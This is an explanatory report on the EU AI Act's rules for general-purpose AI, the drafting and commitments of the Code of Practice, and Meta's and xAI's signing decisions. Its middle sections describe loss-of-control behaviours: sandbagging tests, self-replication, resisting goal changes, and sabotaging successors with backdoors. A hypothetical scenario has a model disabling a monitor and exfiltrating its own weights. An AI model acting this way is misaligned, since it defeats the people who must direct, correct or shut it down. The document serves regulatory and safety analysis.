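# Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature of the EU AI Code of Practice

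## What the EU AI Act requires of general-purpose AI providers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. That month, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, one of three. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the full code, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

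The code supplements a binding law, the AI Act, and neither company's decision changed its obligations under that law. The Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) came into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) covers the models on which other companies build such products. The Commission alone enforces that chapter, through its AI Office. The chapter applies to a "provider", the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model and wherever it has its headquarters. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing its model on the market.

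### Which models the law covers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream products, but it gives no test that a company could run on its own model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code, supplied a rough one. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on a large amount of data.

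The test is only an indication, and the Commission gave examples of where it gives the wrong result. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold, meets both criteria because it generates text. But it is not a general-purpose model under the law because it performs only one narrow task. Conversely, a model below the threshold is a general-purpose model if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

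A much smaller group of models carries what the Act calls systemic risk. This risk is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale through the products built on them, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capability is hard to measure, paragraph 2 presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

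The 10^25 figure is a hundred times the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model. It is cumulative, so a developer has to count fine-tuning and most of the computation it spent generating private synthetic training data, as well as the main training run. The figure stays the same until the European Commission amends it. However, the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the Commission expects the level that qualifies to rise as the field advances.

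Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, when a model meets the threshold. Because companies plan and reserve computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits (the Commission's example is 2.3 × 10^25) and describes the method used to estimate it. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent.

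A provider may use the notification to argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. In its reading, a model with good safeguards still has systemic risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider manages that risk. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk on its own initiative and can fine the provider.

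### What providers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model, large or small, owes four things under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text:

- technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, for the AI Office and national authorities when they ask for it;
- information for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into products of their own, so that they understand what it can and cannot do;
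- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the notices by which copyright holders opt out of having their work mined for data;
- a public summary of the content on which the provider trained the model, following a template from the AI Office.

The Act partly exempts open-source models, which matters for Meta because it published the weights (the trained parameters) of its Llama models for anyone to download. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and makes its weights, architecture and usage information public, need not produce the technical documentation or the information for downstream providers. It must still adopt the copyright policy and produce the public summary. The licence has to allow anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer may not charge for it. Most importantly, the exemption does not cover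 models with systemic risk, so their developers have the same obligations whether the models are open or closed.

Article 55, which the European Commission explains in a Q&A page, places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models using standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack.

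These duties apply for the whole life of a model, which the European Commission counts from the start of the large pre-training run, long before release. In its guidelines, the Commission also interprets "serious incident" to include the self-exfiltration of a model's parameters, meaning a model copying itself out of its developer's systems.

Article 55 does not list the systemic risks that providers must assess. Article 56 leaves it to codes of practice to identify their type and nature. Meta therefore has the same legal duty to assess these risks as any other provider of a model with systemic risk, but the specific instruction to treat loss of control (humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model) as one of them comes from the code's safety chapter.

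### Voluntary code, compulsory duties

Three provisions determine the code's legal status. Article 56 tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) set out the code's legal consequences in nearly identical words, the first for the duties of all providers and the second for the extra duties that come with systemic risk.

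*Article 53* and *Article 55* each give a provider three ways to demonstrate compliance. It may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists, or comply with such a standard. If it does neither, *Article 55* says it "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". A provider may therefore decline to sign the code, but it must then prove compliance another way.

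A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one gets a "presumption of conformity", to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. In practice, the Commission must presume that the provider is complying unless it can show otherwise. A code of practice gives signatories a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but it carries no such presumption, so they still have to demonstrate it.

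The European Commission described adherence to the code as a "straightforward way of demonstrating compliance" and called the code a temporary tool for use until standards arrive. A year later, the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, stated that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. Signatories therefore have no legal shield that Meta lacks, though Meta gave up a substantial convenience when it refused to sign in July 2025.

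Even that convenience depends on an official finding that the code is adequate. Originally the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states, made that assessment jointly. Since July 2026 the Commission makes it, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion; artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* prints the new wording and the old one after it. The code of July 2025 passed. Had there been no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules on every provider, so there was something compulsory waiting behind the voluntary tool. (The 2026 amendment also removed a separate power to give an approved code general validity across the EU.)

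To sign the code, a person with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, completes a form and emails it to the AI Office. There is no deadline, although the European Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025. Signatories may withdraw at any time. If the code changes, they are invited to sign the new version.

Article 56(7) allows one form of partial signature, in which a provider whose models present no systemic risk may limit itself to the Article 53 duties. The transparency and copyright chapters of the finished code cover those duties. xAI instead signed only the systemic-risk chapter, not the two that apply to all providers. Article 56 does not describe that combination, but the Commission has accepted it. Under its approach, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the code for that chapter's subject and keeps it for the rest.

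### The three chapters

The transparency chapter covers the documentation that providers must give authorities and downstream companies. Its main practical tool is the Model Documentation Form, a single template in which a provider can record what the Act requires: the model's architecture and size, its input and output types, its distribution channels and licence, its training process and type of training data, and the computation and energy used in training. The form specifies who receives each item, so that a company building a product on the model does not get everything the AI Office may ask to see.

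Signatories commit to keeping this documentation up to date, checking its quality, protecting it against alteration, and retaining earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. They also commit to publishing contact details through which the AI Office and downstream companies can request information, and to answering downstream companies' requests for further information, normally within 14 days. Open-source models are exempt to the same extent as under the Act.

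Signatories to the copyright chapter agree to set out the copyright policy that Article 53 requires in a single document and to apply it. Their web crawlers, the programs that gather training data from websites, may not get around paywalls or other technical barriers and must exclude sites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale. The crawlers must also obey robots.txt, the file that specifies which parts of a website crawlers should leave alone, and other suitable machine-readable ways of reserving rights. Signatories also agree to put in place proportionate safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material, and to name a contact to whom rightsholders can complain.

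Neither chapter replaces the public summary of training content. The Commission issued a separate template for that summary on 24 July 2025, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Article 53 requires both signatories and non-signatories to use it.

The safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, and covers how they assess and contain that risk, including loss of control. It overlaps slightly with the transparency chapter. An annex to the Act requires some extra documentation from these providers, and ETO's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, a copy of the text in an archive of AI laws, includes a note that the safety chapter covers this part. By signing the safety chapter, xAI therefore also took on some of the documentation duties. The table shows how each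 company has to prove compliance as a result. The last row applies to Meta only for models with systemic risk.

| Duty | Source in the Act | Chapter of the code | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities and downstream providers | Article 53(1)(a) and (b) | Transparency | Own means | Own means, apart from the systemic-risk part |
| Copyright policy | Article 53(1)(c) | Copyright | Own means | Own means |
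| Public summary of training content | Article 53(1)(d) | None | Commission's template | Commission's template |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Article 55(1) | Safety and security | Own means | Code |

### What the Commission promised signatories and told everyone else

The Commission explained in its July 2025 guidelines what "own means" would involve. By then the code was public and companies were deciding whether to sign.

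The European Commission said that, for providers that adhere to the code, it would focus enforcement on monitoring their adherence. It expressed "increased trust" in signatories because they are open about how they comply. It also said it may, depending on the circumstances, count commitments a provider has carried out as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. The Commission added on its question-and-answer page that, in the first year, if a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it do so.

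The Commission says that providers outside the code "will have to report" to the AI Office the measures they have taken. They are "expected to explain" how those measures satisfy the Act, "for instance" through a gap analysis that compares their measures with those in the code. They "may also be subject to a larger number of requests for information", and to requests for access to the model so that the AI Office can evaluate it, at any point in the model's life. The Commission's stated reason is that it will know less about how these providers comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes to the model after release.

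The guidelines are not binding on providers, as the Commission acknowledges in them, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Reporting has the strongest legal basis, because Articles 53 and 55 require a provider outside the code to demonstrate its means of compliance to the Commission. The gap analysis has the weakest, because it is only one example of a possible explanation and a company could offer another. Still, the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, which contain no other example of a satisfactory explanation, and the Act does not define "alternative adequate means". A company in Meta's position therefore has a strong incentive to measure itself against the code it refused to sign.

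Both signatories and non-signatories carry burdens. The AI Office expects providers of models with systemic risk to report proactively whether or not they have signed the code. Signatories have also committed to specific measures, which non-signatories can replace with others. In an answer about the changes due on 2 August 2026, the European Commission wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models had signed.

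### The calendar

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers that were already training a model with systemic risk on that date, or planning to train one, had two weeks to notify the Commission if they intended to put it on the EU market.

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties for the following year, because its powers to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines did not begin until 2 August 2026. It maintained that the duties still applied in the meantime, and announced that from 2 August 2026 it would fine providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". This wording covers failings that still exist in August 2026, but does not settle what happens to a provider that broke the rules in the first year and had fixed the problem by the end of it.

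Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so the later deadline also covers updates to an older model, and only a model from a new run is subject to the ordinary dates. Providers do not have to retrain older models, or make them unlearn material, where that is impossible for things done in the past or where the information would be disproportionately hard to recover, but they must disclose and justify such gaps. Meta and xAI both had models on the market before August 2025, and the Act's duties do not fully apply to those models until August 2027.

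In July 2026 the European Union used the Digital Omnibus to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because technical standards were late. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

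## How the code was written and what it requires on loss of control

The AI Act called for a code of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before its duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Standards bodies could not have written a harmonised standard by then, and in 2024 few AI companies had a settled way of managing the risks of their most capable models. Lawmakers therefore chose a code written with input from companies, academics and civil society groups.

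The AI Office at first planned to work behind closed doors but opened the process after public and political pressure, according to Laura Caroli's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. About 1,000 people attended the first plenary on 30 September 2024. More than two-thirds were academics and individual experts, 21 percent came from industry, and 4 percent came from companies that develop models. Those companies also had their own workshops, where Caroli expected the frankest exchanges because the developers would have to carry out the rules.

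The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. One group wrote the rules on transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio the group on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the group on governance. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), lists the three chairs and six vice-chairs by name.

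The drafting process drew 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first and 336 on the second. The number of commitments that applied only to providers of models with systemic risk fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and ten in the final safety chapter. Part of the drop came from merging commitments, but some also became weaker. In the third draft, signatories promised not to retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks. In the final text, non-retaliation is one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture". The code was published ten weeks late, about three weeks before the duties began.

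### Loss of control in the drafts

Loss of control was on the list of systemic risks from the first draft to the last, though its name and wording changed. In the first draft, of 14 November 2024, it meant an inability to control powerful autonomous models, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The automation of AI research was listed separately. Signatories had to base their risk assessment on that list, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*.

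Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, objected to including loss of control in the list of risks. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". The company argued that the list copied the priorities of a few large developers and would draw effort away from more likely harms, such as mass outages caused by faulty AI-written code. It also argued that automating AI research was not a risk in itself and at most contributed to other risks.

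A week later, on 19 December 2024, the European Commission published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024). The draft moved automated AI research from a separate risk into a broader category, renamed "loss of human oversight", which also covered models that evade oversight or deceive people. Hugging Face lost on the larger question, because the draft committed signatories to treating loss of human oversight as a systemic risk, together with four others: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination.

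In March 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) returned to the name "loss of control" because stakeholders had found it clearer, and kept assessment of the risk compulsory. The drafters removed discrimination from the compulsory list, along with other risks that they considered serious but better handled by other parts of the AI Act or by other laws. They also wrote their longest description of loss of control, which included self-replication, self-improvement and resistance to goal modification. To show companies what an unacceptable level of this risk might look like, they gave the example of a model that sabotages its successors by poisoning their training data and inserting backdoors into the code that runs them.

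The final text is shorter, but the assessment is still compulsory. The third draft referred to an inability to "oversee and control" autonomous models, which may result in large-scale threats. The final definition drops the references to autonomy and scale and lists three things people must be able to do with a model: direct it, modify it and shut it down. Scale still matters because the chapter covers only systemic risks as the Act defines them. A company can test whether a model obeys a shutdown command, but it has no obvious way to test for an "inability to oversee" one. The new wording partly addresses Hugging Face's complaint about the missing definition.

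### The final definition and the other compulsory risks

The chapter defines loss of control as the risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy by a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Such risks may emerge from:

- misalignment with human intent or values;
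- self-reasoning, a model's ability to reason about itself and its environment, including whether someone is testing it;
- self-replication, in which a model makes copies of itself;
- self-improvement;
- deception, meaning behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, as when a model notices a test and deliberately does badly in it;
- resistance to goal modification, in which a model acts to stop people from changing what it pursues;
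- power-seeking behaviour;
- autonomously creating or improving AI models or systems.

None of these amounts to loss of control by itself. A model that can copy itself in a laboratory test remains under control as long as people can stop it. The drafters had already clarified in the second draft that capabilities are not risks in themselves, though capabilities are reasons to look more closely. A longer appendix adds circumstances that can increase the risk, such as the tools a model can use, how much human oversight it has, and its interactions with other AI systems.

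Signatories must always assess three other risks. The first is that a model helps people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or contributes to such accidents. The second is cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. The third is harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers. These harms mostly involve someone misusing the model. Loss of control can occur without a malicious user, so a company cannot prevent it merely by training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

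### The ten commitments

Long before a company that signs the chapter has a model to sell, Commitment 1 requires it to write a safety framework explaining how it will assess and contain systemic risks. The framework sets out risk tiers (levels of danger that the company defines in advance), the safeguards each tier requires, and estimates of when the company's models will pass the highest tier they have reached. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. After release, it must review the framework at least every 12 months, and earlier if it has reason to think the framework no longer works.

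The framework also has to state who is responsible for what, which **Commitment 8** covers. The four responsibilities are overseeing systemic risk, managing it, monitoring how others manage it, and assuring the board that the arrangements work. A company can satisfy the commitment by meeting a list of conditions, one of which is that the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis with a checklist.

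**Commitment 2** requires a signatory to identify any systemic risks its model might pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and to include the four compulsory risks whatever it finds. For each risk, it must then write scenarios describing how the harm could come about. The third draft added the scenario requirement, so every signatory has to supply the threat model for loss of control that Hugging Face had found missing.

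Under **Commitment 3**, the company analyses each risk. It gathers information that does not depend on its own model, from sources such as research, incident databases and forecasts. It then tests the model, works out how the model could lead to harm, and estimates how probable and severe the harm is, using either a number or a label such as "moderate". The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended probing for behaviour nobody anticipated. The testing teams need enough time, and the chapter describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks.

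Testers must also bring out the model's full capabilities, which is called elicitation. They must minimise the chance that weak prompts or missing tools make the model look less capable than it is, and the chance that it deceives them by underperforming on purpose. Deliberate underperformance is particularly serious for loss of control, because the abilities being tested include the ability to deceive testers. The company must therefore give its evaluators suitable access to the model's internals, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

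In addition to the company's own staff, qualified outside evaluators with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company must test the model. A company can skip outside testing if its model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model", a category that can include models already on the market when the chapter came out. It can also skip it if it searched early (for example, through a public call open for 20 business days) and found nobody suitable, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, other outside evaluators must get free access for further research, and the company may not normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

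Under **Commitment 4**, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing its findings with the tiers in its framework, adding a safety margin for later improvements in the model, weaknesses in the tests, and safeguards that fail. It may proceed only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. This applies to developing and using the model as well as selling it, which matters because a developer could lose control of a model before it has any customers. If the risk is too high, the company must, as necessary, withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, add safeguards, and repeat the risk identification, analysis and acceptance decision.

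**Commitment 5** requires safety mitigations that hold up when people try to defeat them, such as cleaning the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, releasing it in stages, and defending against a model that tries to undermine its other safeguards. **Commitment 6** covers security against theft and unauthorised access. It lists AI models as possible insider threats, along with disgruntled employees and spies, and includes sandboxes (isolated computing environments) as a defence against a model copying itself out. The security measures no longer apply once the company has published the model's weights, or if a more capable model is already free to download.

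Under **Commitment 7**, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report may be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company has sent an interim version. The report justifies the conclusion that the risks are acceptable, gives the safety margins, and sets out conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It contains all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and compares the risk with and without safeguards. It also covers changes that make oversight harder, such as the model's written reasoning becoming less legible to people. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months.

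Commitment 9 covers the reporting of serious incidents. The deadline depends on the harm and is counted from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved.

| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
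| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. No reporting deadline is specific to loss of control. A model that resisted shutdown without harming anyone or moving any weights would not trigger any of these deadlines, but the company would have to consider the near miss when it reviewed its framework and its Model Report.

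**Commitment 10** requires signatories to keep documentation for at least ten years after release. They must publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a company expects to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The company, its tests and its figures are invented, but the steps and deadlines come from the Act and the chapter. The drafters had the most advanced models in mind and assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow these rules, but the presumption still applies to this model.

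The company notifies the Commission on 1 February and therefore has to confirm its framework by 1 March. For loss of control, it builds a simulated computer network and instructs the model to copy its own weights to an outside server without setting off an alarm. The share of attempts that succeed determines the tier:

| Undetected successes | Tier | Rule in the company's framework |
|---|---|---|
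| Under 20 percent | None | Release with ordinary safeguards |
| 20 percent to under 60 percent | 1 | Release only if extra safeguards bring successes below 4 percent |
| 60 percent or more | 2 | No release |

The company's previous model succeeded in 6 percent of attempts. In its framework, the company justifies these boundaries and estimates that one of its models will reach Tier 1 within a year. It sets a safety margin of five percentage points on the tiers, in case its testers fail to bring out the model's full ability or later updates improve it. In practice, Tier 1 therefore begins at 15 percent and Tier 2 at 55 percent. For the same reasons, the company lowers the limit on successes with extra safeguards from 4 percent to 2 percent.

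The company next identifies the risks. Loss of control is on the list automatically, and the company writes a scenario for it. In the scenario, a customer uses the model as a coding agent with wide access to a network. The model treats a monitoring program as an obstacle to its task, switches it off and copies itself to a server that the customer cannot reach, where nobody can shut it down. During training, the company runs quick automated tests and gets 3 percent after 10^25 operations and 9 percent after 2 × 10^25.

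The testers run the full evaluation after training. They give the model the tools it would have as a coding agent, fine-tune a copy to perform as well as it can, and read its reasoning for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. The model succeeds in 17 percent of 1,000 attempts. That is below the 20 percent boundary but above the 15 percent at which the margin takes effect, so the company treats the model as Tier 1. The company rates the harm as unlikely but very severe. With only ordinary safeguards, the risk is unacceptable and the company may not release the model.

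The company adds a second, independent monitor, cuts the model off from the servers that hold its weights, and requires a person to approve large outgoing transfers. It then repeats the identification and the analysis and finds no new scenario. The model gets past the new safeguards in 15 of 1,000 attempts, or 1.5 percent. An outside evaluator spends 20 business days on the same question and gets 1.8 percent, so both results are under the 2 percent limit. The model is still in Tier 1 because its ability has not changed, but it now meets the conditions for that tier, and the company decides to release it.

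The AI Office receives the Model Report by release day. The report includes the 17 percent and 1.5 percent figures, the reasons for the margin, and the outside evaluator's findings, and it states that the justification would fail if customers could turn off the second monitor. Two months later, the company discovers that the model, working as an agent on the company's own network, has copied some of its weights to an outside server. The company has five days to send an initial report. It must also update the Model Report and reconsider whether the risk is still acceptable.

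### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The result in this example depended on a boundary the company chose. If it had set Tier 1 at 30 percent with the same margin, the tier would have taken effect at 25 percent, and it could have released the same model, with the same 17 percent result, under ordinary safeguards.

The chapter mainly limits the form of that choice. For the four compulsory risks, tiers must be measurable and defined by a model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. The text does not specify how much danger is "acceptable", and it requires only that safety margins be "appropriate", without setting a size.

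Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) acknowledged that providers set their own level of acceptable risk, but argued that fixing it in advance stops them from adjusting it when they want to release a model. This is only partly true, because a signatory can still revise its framework. It must record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days, so the regulator would be told if a company raised its threshold shortly before a release. CSET also pointed out that existing practice was worse, since most companies had not defined any acceptable level of risk.

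Earlier drafts gave companies less freedom in defining risk tiers. The second draft required an unacceptable tier for every identified risk and, where possible, tiers that followed a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The drafters removed the common scale from the third draft, explaining that it contradicted the freedom to define tiers in different ways, such as by capabilities or by harmful outcomes. The final text no longer requires an explicitly unacceptable tier either.

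The drafters' broader reason was that nobody yet knew the best way to measure these risks. They wanted companies to compete in finding better methods, and wrote that a company that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently deserves recognition. Their closing statement also mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". Caroli had made a similar point about the first draft, saying that in aviation or energy people know what level of risk is intolerable and can measure it, while the study of frontier AI was too recent for that. The argument is especially strong for loss of control, which has no long record of accidents from which to derive a number.

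This is a good argument against writing a number into the code in 2025, but a weaker one for leaving the number to the company that earns money from the release. CSET noted that commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution. The AI Office can narrow the choice later, because signatories agreed to interpret the chapter in line with any guidance it issues.

More than a year after publication, criticism had shifted to how companies justify their choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argued that the chapter requires a justification for risk tiers but doesn't define an adequate one, so value judgements pass for technical findings. For example, OpenAI made the cautious choice to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals in capability tests as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. In an example that bears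 directly on loss of control, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released it anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. Better science can measure how much monitoring has deteriorated, but deciding how much deterioration is acceptable is still a value judgement.

Researchers and the public are badly placed to dispute such decisions because they see only what the companies choose or need to publish, while the AI Office sees every signatory's full reasoning. The second draft would have required signatories to publish their frameworks and Model Reports, with redactions. In the third draft, the drafters limited this to cases where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate risk, to keep closer to the wording of the Act. The final text requires only summaries in those cases.

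Martino Lena proposed that the next revision of the code include a public list, kept by the AI Office, of the points in a model's life when companies make value judgements. Each provider would have to record its decision at every point and the principle behind it, so that the AI Office could compare companies and question outliers. This would restore some of the comparability the drafters gave up in March 2025, though companies would still set their own limits.

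## Meta's refusal in July 2025

Meta objected to European AI regulation before anyone had drafted the code. In the summer of 2024, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Spotify head Daniel Ek warned in a joint statement that "risk-averse, complex regulation" could stop Europe from profiting from AI, according to ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*.

### Objections to the drafts

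In early January 2025, eight digital-industry lobby groups told the Commission that the code would impose "additional requirements of a political or legislative nature" outside the scope of the Act, Stieffatre reported in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025). Joel Kaplan, who was taking over from Nick Clegg as Meta's head of global policy, made the same complaint at a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February. *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive* (Kroet, 2025) quoted him as saying that the draft contained rules that "go beyond the AI Act in ways that are, frankly, unworkable" and that Meta would not sign it as it stood. Stieffatre also reported the objection that the code put "unnecessary hurdles" in the way of "Western open-source AI models".

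Kaplan was talking about the second draft, since the third did not appear until March. Over the following months the drafters removed several requirements that burdened developers, including the common scale for risk tiers and the general duty to publish safety frameworks. They also dropped a copyright measure on "memorisation", a model's tendency to store and repeat its training texts, according to COMMUNIA (2025), a European group that campaigns for the public domain. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, said that providers had won "important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold the code, IAPP reported in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Outside evaluation stayed compulsory despite talk of removing it, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's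 Legal Edge, 2025).

### Kaplan's statement of 18 July

The day after the code came out, Meta said that it wanted to study the text before deciding. A week later, on Friday 18 July, Kaplan announced on LinkedIn that Meta had carefully reviewed the code and would not sign. Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", he wrote, in a post that Kroet covered in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He made three claims about the code:

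- It creates "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers".
- It contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".
- Its over-reach will "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that want to build businesses on those models.

Kaplan's post is only a few sentences long, and he did not identify any measure, chapter or uncertainty in it. Anyone testing his claims therefore has to work out which parts of the code they could refer to.

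Kaplan did not mention loss of control in his post, so it does not show whether Meta considers it a real risk or objects to having to assess it. Meta's own safety frameworks are a better source for its position.

He also did not explain why Meta rejected all three chapters. The Commission had already clarified that signatories could opt out of individual chapters, as MLex noted in *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), so Meta could have signed only those it found acceptable. Meta signed a different EU code in 2026, so it was not opposed to codes of practice on principle.

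### Measures beyond the Act

The European Commission denies that the code goes beyond the Act, on the grounds that a voluntary code imposes no obligations. This is legally correct but does not fully answer Kaplan's objection, because signatories agree to carry out the measures and the AI Office monitors whether they do. If the measures go beyond the Act, signatories end up doing more than the law requires.

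Article 56 leaves room for a code to go beyond the duties in Articles 53 and 55, because it calls for codes that cover "at least" those duties. Those articles are also so short that almost any concrete measure adds something to them, so it is fairer to ask whether a measure explains how to perform a duty in the Act or adds a duty that a provider could lawfully ignore.

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk but does not specify who does the testing. Recital 114, in the preamble, refers to testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own, and the wording of this one leaves room for a company to test its models entirely in-house.

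Signatories to the safety chapter mostly lose the choice of whether to use outside evaluators, because the chapter requires them in all but two situations. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* made the same point about the first draft, noting that the Act did not yet provide for external audits. Kaplan's charge therefore holds for this measure, but "far beyond the scope" overstates it, because lawmakers had external testing in mind and the drafters changed it from an option to the default.

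The charge is stronger for a related measure that applies after release. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train on the evaluators' work without permission, and promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. Recital 114 mentions monitoring a model after release, but neither it nor Article 55 gives outsiders a right to free access or protection from retaliation. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's site, a signatory can provide the access by publishing the model's weights, so the measure would have been less of a burden for Meta than for most companies.

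Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and "in particular" for identifying and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. The table compares this duty with the main measures in the code's copyright chapter, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces.

| Measure in the code | Basis in Article 53 | Does it go beyond the Act? |
|---|---|---|
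| Crawlers obey robots.txt and other machine-readable opt-outs | The article expressly requires respect for opt-outs | No |
| Crawlers do not get around paywalls | General duty; EU law allows data mining only of lawfully accessed works | No |
| Crawlers avoid sites that courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers | General duty; the article does not mention excluding sites | Partly |
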